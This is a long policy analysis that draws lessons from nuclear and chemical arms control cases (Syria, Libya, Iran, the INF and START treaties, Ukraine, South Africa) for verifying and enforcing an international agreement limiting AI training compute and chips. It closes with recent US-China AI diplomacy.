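The doubts about Syria proved right. In Iraq, the remaining doubts were mostly about weapons that no longer existed. In Libya, a cooperative government had hidden weapons that nobody was looking for. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that whether a government cooperates or obstructs is not a reliable sign of how many weapons it has kept.

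These cases are also unusual because outsiders eventually got to search each country and question the old government's weapons experts once its officials were no longer in charge. Inspectors rarely get that chance when the government that wrote the declaration stays in power, so they may never learn what it left out.

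## How long compliance lasted and who ended it

Assad's government broke its agreement as soon as it submitted its declaration, which was false. In most of the other cases, compliance lasted for years, and the stronger party was often the one that ended it.

| Case | How long the terms held | How they ended | Who broke them first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | Never fully | Hidden weapons, then new sarin attacks in 2017 | Syria |
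| Libya | 2003–11 | Western air strikes helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi | Disputed, since nobody had promised in writing to leave him in power |
| Iran | January 2016–May 2018 | The United States withdrew | United States |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019, in dispute from 2014 | The United States withdrew over a Russian missile | Russia, by the American and NATO account |
| START I | 1994–2009 | Expired on schedule | Nobody |
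| New START | 2011–26 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired three years later | Russia |
| Ukraine | 1994–2014 | Russia seized Crimea | Russia |
| South Africa | 1991 to the present | Still in force | Nobody |

### Libya and the intervention of 2011

An uprising against Qaddafi began in February 2011, and his forces fired on protesters. On March 17 the Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, with Russia and China abstaining. American, French and British forces attacked two days later. Rebels killed Qaddafi on October 20.

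Libya asked for a security guarantee in 2003 and did not get one, according to the Wilson Center. Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam said that one of his father's hardest considerations was the risk that disarming would make it easier for Western powers to back a popular revolt. Western governments later acted against Qaddafi because of how he treated the uprising, not because of his weapons, so they did not formally break the 2003 deal. But he had disarmed partly to make his government safer, and two of the countries he made the deal with helped overthrow that government.

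It is much less clear that keeping the nuclear program would have saved Qaddafi. Given the state of the program, Libya would very probably not have had a bomb by the end of 2008, although two senior officials later claimed that it was five years from one when it gave the program up. An unfinished program can also attract an attack, as when Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007. Qaddafi still had mustard agent in 2011, including hidden shells ready to fire, but it did not deter NATO. Keeping the centrifuges would, however, have given him something to bargain with, since he could at least have offered to give them up in return for a ceasefire.

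Other governments drew the simpler lesson that giving up weapons programs was a mistake. A retrospective by the Stimson Center, a Washington research group, collects some of their statements. North Korea called the Libyan deal "an invasion tactic to disarm the country", and in 2016 its state news agency said Saddam's and Qaddafi's governments were destroyed because they had given up their nuclear programs. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Qaddafi for shipping away his equipment in return for diplomatic rewards that amounted to candy.

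These statements are weak evidence that Libya changed either government's plans. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so it was justifying a choice it had made. Iran agreed to the JCPOA four years after Khamenei's speech and shipped out most of its enriched uranium. However, it kept its centrifuges in the country, where it could use them again, as we would expect of a government that had studied Libya. Libya's example also hindered later diplomacy. When John Bolton, by then President Trump's national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korea threatened to cancel the planned summit with Trump.

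### How the Iran deal came apart

Trump announced the American withdrawal on May 8, 2018, and by November the United States had restored all the sanctions it had lifted. His administration also issued twelve demands, including that Iran end all enrichment and withdraw its forces from Syria. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year while it waited for European governments to make up for the lost trade. They could not, because European companies feared losing the American market more than the Iranian one.

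Iran then left the limits in stages, announcing most of the steps beforehand.

| Date | What Iran did | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the limits on its uranium stock and enrichment level | The United States had moved to stop all Iranian oil exports |
| September–November 2019 | Dropped limits on centrifuge research; resumed enrichment at Fordow | Iran's deadlines for European help had passed |
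| January 2020 | Renounced the remaining limits on centrifuges | An American drone had killed General Qassem Soleimani |
| January–February 2021 | Enriched to 20 percent; stopped applying the Additional Protocol | Assassins had killed Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60 percent | An explosion had damaged the Natanz plant |

Iran argued that the deal allowed it to stop complying once the United States had stopped. This is a fair defense of the small steps Iran took in 2019, since it could have reversed them within weeks, but a poor defense of the later ones. No power reactor needs uranium enriched to 60 percent, and the British government, in UK Parliament's *Iran Sanctions* (2025), says there is no credible civilian justification for how far Iran went.

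Uranium enriched to 60 percent is closer to weapon-grade than the percentage suggests, because most of the separation is already done. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of other uranium for each atom of uranium-235, while 60 percent material contains only two for every three atoms of uranium-235. Enriching enough for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU starting from natural uranium, but only about 60 SWU starting from 60 percent material if the plant's waste is left at 20 percent uranium-235. The 5,060 old centrifuges that the JCPOA allowed at Natanz would need almost a year for the first job and less than a week for the second, not counting the time to rearrange them.

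By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium. Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) quotes an IAEA yardstick by which that amount would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

### The bombing, snapback and the war

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet, and the United States joined on June 22. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that Vice President JD Vance admitted the day after the U.S. strikes that Washington did not know whether the uranium stockpile had survived. He said the aim was to bury it.

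The bombing also left the inspectors unable to monitor the program. Reuters reported that they had planned to visit the newly declared Isfahan plant on the day the attack began, and they have never seen it. By contrast, everyone knew where the uranium Iran exported in 2015 had gone.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on August 28, 2025. The United States had tried to do so in 2020, but most of the Security Council held that it had lost the right by leaving the 2015 nuclear deal. This time the procedure worked as designed. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes, too few to pass even without a veto, and the sanctions returned in late September.

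Snapback legally restored the old penalties and extended them indefinitely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition*. Iran did not return to compliance. The IAEA and Iran agreed on new inspection arrangements in September 2025, but Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) warned that Iran might have no reason to cooperate with the agency once UN sanctions returned. Iran canceled the arrangement in November. *Snapback*, from the British defense research group RUSI, treats the dispute over the sanctions as part of a wider crisis of legitimacy in international institutions.

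On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei. This time they said openly that they wanted regime change as well as an end to the nuclear and missile threat, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). A government threatened with regime change has little reason to make nuclear concessions, since they would not remove the main danger it faces.

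After a ceasefire in April, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on June 17 that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final deal. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). A president can easily stop issuing such waivers, as Iran saw in 2018.

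The memorandum also committed Iran to keep its nuclear program at the "status quo", but nobody outside Iran knew what the status quo was. Dolzikova pointed out in *The Nuclear Question* that establishing it would take a thorough initial survey, and that the text did not mention systematic IAEA inspections. Within days, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the deal required access for his inspectors, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to grant it. The United States and Iran also disagreed about how long Iran should suspend enrichment and whether the diluted uranium could stay in the country, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. The day after the signing, Acton (2026) had warned in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past* that imprecise wording was hiding such disagreements.

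The memorandum instead broke down over disputes about shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. These led to new strikes at the end of June, and on July 8 Trump called the deal "over", according to Ammon News' *US-Iran 60-day deadline for wider deal expires* (2026). The deadline passed in August without an agreement.

In the quarter before its November 2026 board meeting, the IAEA inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in Iran. Four Western governments told the board that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from the bombed sites. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reported the reply of Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect. He was right that the attacks started the interruption, but Iran is choosing to continue it. Iran has an obvious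 motive, because telling inspectors where the uranium is could also reveal its location to countries that might bomb it.

On December 1, Trump said the United States was no longer looking for an agreement with Iran "in any way, shape, or form", according to Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026). Three days later, Iran called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, and the American blockade of Iranian ports continued, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

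### The end of the superpower treaties

The INF Treaty lasted 31 years, but its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. American officials said that Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, a kind of test the treaty allowed for some missiles, and then flew it a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. They said the tests together gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

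Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometers and displayed the missile in January 2019. American officials stayed away because no one can determine a missile's range by looking at a parked launcher. Russia also complained that American missile defense launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. NATO backed the American finding, and the treaty ended on August 2, 2019.

Both countries had also lost some interest in the ban. China, which had never joined, had built a large force of such missiles, and Russian leaders had been complaining since 2007 that Russia's neighbors could have weapons that Russia could not. The 1987 treaty had removed the missiles that the two sides pointed at each other, but it did not limit those of other countries.

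New START's inspections stopped almost six years before the treaty and its limits expired in February 2026. The United States and Russia paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after invading Ukraine. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation but said Russia would respect the limits on warheads and launchers. With no inspections or data exchange, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence to check Russia's compliance.

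### Ukraine and South Africa

For twenty years, Russia kept the promise it made in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders. It seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. After the first attack, Ukraine asked for the consultations that the memorandum provided for, and Russia refused to attend. Its foreign minister later claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but the text also covers borders and conventional force.

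The security assurance Ukraine received for giving up its warheads deserves more criticism than the decision to give them up. The assurance named no penalty for breaking it and relied on a Security Council where Russia had a veto. Critics often say Ukraine should have kept the warheads, and John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, argued in 1993 that a nuclear deterrent was the only reliable way to keep Russia out. A working arsenal might well have done so, but Ukraine lacked the launch codes and would have needed years to create one, with Russia and the United States both trying to stop it.

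South Africa's disarmament has lasted 35 years because its governments have not wanted nuclear weapons. Cuban troops had left Angola by 1991, and the ANC, which had opposed the bomb, has led every government since 1994. South Africa also had no continuing bargain that others could break. Sanctions ended along with apartheid, and no foreign power has since had a reason to restore them or to overthrow the government. Disarmament would not be physically hard to undo, since the country still has highly enriched uranium from the program, under IAEA inspection, and turned down American requests to give it up.

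### What could be undone

The effect of destroying weapons or shipping them out of the country lasts longer than limits that depend on continued consent, but how much longer depends on whether the state can replace the weapons.

| Gain | What undoing it would take | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Libya's centrifuges, moved to Tennessee | A new foreign supplier | Not undone |
| Ukraine's warheads, sent to Russia | A new nuclear weapons program | Not undone |
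| INF missiles, destroyed | New missiles from existing industries | Both countries developed new ones |
| Iran's exported uranium | A few years of enrichment | Replaced with more dangerous material |
| New START warhead limits | Loading stored warheads onto existing missiles | No limit since February 2026 |
| Iran's enrichment caps | A government decision | Abandoned from 2019 |
| Inspections in Iran | A government decision | Cut back in 2021, mostly stopped in 2025 |

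None of the 2,692 missiles eliminated under the INF Treaty returned to service. But the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of formerly banned range 16 days after the treaty ended, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. Libya could not replace its centrifuges so easily because it had never learned to make them.

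Iran could dilute its uranium and put its advanced centrifuges back in storage, but its engineers would still know what they learned by running them after 2019. A return to the 2015 limits would therefore set back its nuclear program less than it did the first time.

Libya and Ukraine traded things they could not easily get back for goodwill and assurances that other governments could withdraw at any time. Iran kept the means to retaliate, so it could respond to the American withdrawal by enriching again. Enrichment gave Iran some leverage for a few years, but it also gave Israel and the United States a reason to bomb the country.

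## Whether an AI agreement could set limits that inspectors can check

Libya's disarmament lasted partly because Libya could not make new centrifuges, while Iran could drop its enrichment limits whenever its government chose. An AI agreement would likewise last longer if it limited something that inspectors could count and that a cheater could not quickly replace.

Companies build AI through training runs, which are very long calculations on specialized chips in data centers. The resulting model consists of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but that a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. The table rates what an agreement could limit.

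| Object | Counting it | Hiding it | Copying it | Destroying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Fairly easy when new, harder once sold | Hard in bulk, easy in small numbers | Very hard | Easy, and inspectors can watch |
| Large data centers | Easy | Hard, because they use so much power | Slow and expensive | Easy to switch off, costly to dismantle |
| Large training runs | Requires records of what the chips did | Possible among other work on the same chips | Possible for anyone with the chips, data and methods | Inspectors can stop a run but can't undo a finished one |
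| Finished models | Hard | Very easy | Very easy | Easy to delete one copy, but nobody can prove there are no others |

Of the things an AI agreement could limit, chips are the most like missiles because they are physical objects. A few factories make virtually all advanced chips, so inspectors could count new ones as they leave. Chips already in use are harder to trace, especially smuggled ones.

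A limit on finished models would be the hardest to check. The weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different chips. Barnett concludes that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted them all. Iraq could not prove it had destroyed its shells either, but inspectors there could at least dig up fragments. Barnett therefore wants governments to limit training, before a dangerous model exists.

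### The hopeful case

Baker draws "qualified optimism" about AI from the history of nuclear inspections. For each main objection governments might raise, Baker looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame one at least as serious. Governments might not want to disclose where their data centers are, but the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. Governments might also worry that inspectors would learn their secrets, but New START inspectors counted warheads under a soft cover that hid their design. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centers would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

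This optimism depends on two preparations. Engineers would need a secure and affordable way to prove what a chip had been used for without revealing the details, perhaps through a log that shows any tampering. Governments would also need to start a limited inspection system that they could expand later, as they did with nuclear inspections.

Baker also finds that the strongest inspection system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but successful cheating would not be known. Neither superpower is widely thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than its treaties allowed, so those inspections were never tested against cheating on that scale.

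*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of an agreement that the United States and China would lead. Barnett and the other coauthors all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses.

| Training run | Rule |
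|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP (a trillion trillion) | Banned |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve |
| New model, below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would cover many existing kinds of model. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times the permitted amount of computation.

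Each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared data centers. Within 120 days it would submit a register of these chips, listing their locations, types and any available serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until they were destroyed under supervision. The register would work much like the data exchanges and missile markings of START I.

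*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds joint monitoring of data center gates, modeled on START I, and rates it highly feasible within two years. Cameras inside would catch anyone adding, removing or modifying chips. These measures would show where the chips are but not what they are calculating. Tools to check the calculations are still prototypes at most, according to Barnett, and would have to withstand attacks by governments.

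### How many chips a capped run needs

Suppose a country wants to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the draft allows, in 30 days (2,592,000 seconds). An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40 percent of that speed.

Work per chip = 989 trillion × 0.40 × 2,592,000 = about 1.025 × 10²¹ FLOP

Chips needed = 10²⁴ ÷ (1.025 × 10²¹) = about 975

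At 50 percent of full speed, the country would need 780 H100s. Newer chips are faster. If they were two and a half times as fast as an H100, the country would need about 390 of them at the original 40 percent.

The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside declared sites, and a cluster of that size would take five years to do the same work. At today's efficiency, one small hidden cluster therefore poses little threat. Several working together could pose a greater one, and Barnett warns that companies are getting better at training models across separate sites.

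The calculation also implies that the register would have to be very accurate. If a country owns the equivalent of a million H100s and inspectors can account for 99.9 percent of them, the missing 1,000 are enough for a run just over the limit every month. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A small percentage error in South Africa's uranium accounts was similarly enough to hide material for several bombs.

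### How better methods erode the limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. Scher and colleagues assume that the amount needed falls to a third each year. The next table shows how many H100s a country would need to train, in 30 days, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. The last column shows when 16 chips, the largest cluster that can stay outside declared sites, would be enough.

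| Yearly reduction | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Down to 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 488 | 244 | 122 | 5.9 years |
| 3-fold | 325 | 108 | 36 | 3.7 years |
| 10-fold | 98 | 10 | 1 | 1.8 years |
| 50-fold | 20 | Under 1 | Under 1 | 1.1 years |

Threefold a year now looks too slow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, the draft's small-cluster limit would stop working in less than two years.

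Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two- to sixfold from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds about sixfold overall and ninefold among the most advanced models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation.

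All of these estimates may be out of date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly they predict text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so this figure can't be converted directly into a saving in computation, but it is a reason to doubt the lower estimates.

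The price of using a finished model can fall because chips get cheaper or companies compete, neither of which reduces the computation needed for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, better methods cut the price of using open models about 3.2-fold a year at a fixed score on a science test. The table excludes this figure because it describes running models rather than training them.

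A cap on the size of training runs might also slow the improvements in methods that would weaken the cap over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that better methods save far more computation in large training runs than in small ones. Over ten years, they may have reduced the computation needed for tiny runs only about 20-fold, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000-fold. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), if progress depends on scale in this way, AI abilities could eventually stagnate once training runs stopped growing.

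This argument is serious, but its evidence comes from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the draft's cap. Epoch AI also attributes much of the saving to better training data, some of it generated by existing models that would still be available under a cap.

Scher and colleagues propose lowering the cap as methods improve and banning the research that improves them. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, which is more practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But inspectors can't count ideas, and the Iran deal's ban on weapon design work had the same weakness. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

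Another option is to limit what training achieves instead of how much computation it uses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, as a shared measure for safety standards. Better training methods would not erode such a limit, because they would lower the measured loss. But in Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable. OpenAI's published figures also come from tests on the company's own code, whereas inspectors would need a common test that no country had trained its models on.

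### Secrets and shared hardware

In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could help tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also be used to spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley thinks AI inspections would face a worse version of this problem (*Proving the Negative*, 2026).

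To confirm that a data center had not carried out a banned run, inspectors might ask how many chips it had, how they were connected and how busy they were. The answers could also reveal how quickly the host country could mobilize its computing power in a crisis, and how a leading company organizes its research. If the country restricted access to protect these secrets, its rival would be less sure of compliance and would ask for more access. Better analysis might not help, because the AI tools that detect violations can also infer secrets from data that seems harmless, even years later.

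Missile inspectors could often tell permitted weapons from banned ones. At Votkinsk, they did this by measuring part of the missile through its canister. AI training runs are harder to tell apart because permitted and banned runs can use the same chips in the same building, which may also handle commercial products, intelligence analysis and military work. Biotechnology is a closer comparison because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspectors, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets.

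Daley wants monitoring to reveal whether a country has complied and as little else as possible, and to let the country check what inspectors have collected. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of additional information in six narrow tasks, but not across a whole agreement with a hostile government. Baker is optimistic on the assumption that engineers will solve this problem, so it is the most important gap in the hopeful case. Miars and colleagues also expect deep access to AI systems and training data to be much harder to obtain than reporting requirements.

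### Who would inspect

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* examines 99 inspection and compliance arrangements in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Institutions such as the IAEA carried out only 5 percent of the arrangements in two-party treaties, but 47 percent of those in treaties with more parties. Institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and electronic seals, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

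Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend a new international body for AI. It would continuously monitor signs such as electricity use and chip exports, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, without any government having to make an accusation. That would address one failure in Syria, where no state requested a challenge inspection.

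The findings are a fairly weak basis for this design. They came from the same two-day event in April 2026 as the scores by Miars and colleagues, and they show which features occur together without showing which ones work. The IAEA may use more cameras simply because it has more than 1,300 facilities to watch. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also acknowledge that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, while chemical weapons inspectors can still mostly use procedures from 1997. Hiring would also be difficult, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

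Scher and colleagues propose combining an international technical body with separate vetoes for American and Chinese inspectors over each monitored run. This arrangement better suits an agreement that would begin as a bargain between two rivals, since neither is likely to rely on someone else's inspectors.

### Removal or lasting restraint

Once the last declared chemicals had left Syria, inspectors could confirm that the shipments were complete. Inspectors could never finish verifying a cap on AI training, because a country that complied last month could start a banned run today. They would also have to catch the run before it finished because, as Daley notes, other governments get no warning if they learn of it only after the model has been trained and copied.

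| AI rule | Can inspectors confirm a final state? | What they must keep checking |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy a declared stock of chips | Yes | New production and hidden chips |
| Switch off a declared data center | Yes | That it stays off |
| Move known clusters into declared sites | Yes | Later movements and undeclared clusters |
| Cap training runs | No | What every large cluster is doing |
| Ban some kinds of research | No | What researchers are working on |
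| Delete a model | No, because copies may survive | Any chips that could run a copy |

Rules about physical objects most resemble the arms control rules that succeeded, but destroyed chips are easier to replace than Libya's centrifuges were, as long as chip factories keep running.

New chips also make a long pause harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their best AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years, it would need less than six months because it would have far more chips. The leader would then have less time to respond, so it would need more intensive monitoring to deter cheating.

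In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures depend on values that Gan assumed, so they are not forecasts. But any agreement that restricts how countries use their chips, but not how many they have, faces the same underlying problem.

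Limiting the number of chips would slow this process. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They did not propose this because it would also end the safe use of existing AI.

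## Whether states could be made to keep an AI agreement

Even if inspectors could count every advanced chip, some government would still have to act when chips went missing. No state is strong enough to force the United States or China to keep an AI agreement, so each would comply only if it expected to lose by cheating, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. If the United States and China both supported an agreement, they could put heavy pressure on any other country that broke it, as six powers did on Iran. But both would have to keep up the pressure, because a smaller country under pressure from only one could turn to the other for chips and protection.

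### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council uses "AI".

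Some people have compared the U.S.-China channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements in mid-November still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

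The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Their dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

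Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not launch major operations by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call to keep AI under human control but mentions no agreement on military decisions. Neither report mentions any result from the AI dialogue, which was due to meet that month.

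*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. Even a detailed version would be hard to verify, because a weapon that needs an officer's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other.

Nothing agreed so far commits either country to limit its chips, training runs or models, declare its data centers, or admit inspectors. Neither would face a penalty for failing to use the channel. In the classification by Tefera and colleagues, this is at most the weakest kind of oversight, which only lets a party raise concerns. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September meeting's emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability last, according to ABC News' *China and the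 US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That reading is reasonable, and small steps can lead to larger ones. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and later accepted inspections. But the INF Treaty came 24 years after the hotline, and AI is changing much faster than missiles did.

The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. Washington does not allow sales of its best AI chips to China, and Bessent says Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced one Chinese buyers can get. But Chinese companies could rent better chips in other countries. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop this (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Foreign data centers that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must now identify their users. Sellers also face extra licensing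 requirements in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

The two governments also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. Distillation can let a country approach a rival's abilities with less computation than the rival used, so an agreement that capped training without mentioning distillation would leave the parties arguing over what counted as cheating.

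### The political conditions for enforcement

Great-power unity would mean that neither the United States nor China supplied a violator or protected it in the Security Council. They can agree on such things in principle. In September both said that Iran should honor its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump and Xi held the first three-way talks with Putin. The talks could prove historic or become "a quickly forgotten photo op", according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026). They produced no new arms control agreement.

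The two leaders are further apart on AI. Xi called in July for shared rules and technical standards. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Critics doubt that Xi means it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and would gain if others slowed down. Even if they are right, China would not want a third country to overtake it. If the United States and China ever reach an agreement, they are therefore fairly likely to act together against a small violator without powerful friends, but much less likely to do so against an ally of either.

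Washington can withhold chips from China, and Beijing can withhold rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, as it did in 2025 in response to American tariffs. In September 2026 American officials were still trying to restore normal shipments. Each country therefore has a way to punish cheating short of war, though using it would be costly. As under the INF Treaty, the main penalty would be the other side's return to unrestricted competition. That was enough for missiles because a few hidden ones could not change the military balance. But if a few months of secret training could give a country a lasting lead in AI, its rival might respond too late, and an agreement would need much faster enforcement. Experts disagree about whether secret training could produce such a lead.

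The obvious reward for China would be better American chips, though they may be worth less to China than Washington assumes. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while their country built its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. Chips are also an awkward reward because China would need them to cheat. The United States could reduce that danger by delivering them only to data centers that inspectors watch. Supervised access to computing would be a more valuable offer to a smaller country with no chip industry of its own.

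China would also want assurance that it would keep receiving chips if it complied. The United States uses export controls to preserve its lead in AI, so China's compliance would remove only one reason for them. Saddam Hussein was in a similar position and gave up on sanctions relief. Pauly's remedy would be to set aside a supply of chips that depended only on the AI agreement. Tang reports that senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses for advanced chips sold to China, which could obstruct this.

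The current goodwill also depends heavily on the personal relationship between Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his party has just suffered losses in the midterms. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect Washington's changing politics and the new chip rules to test the truce.

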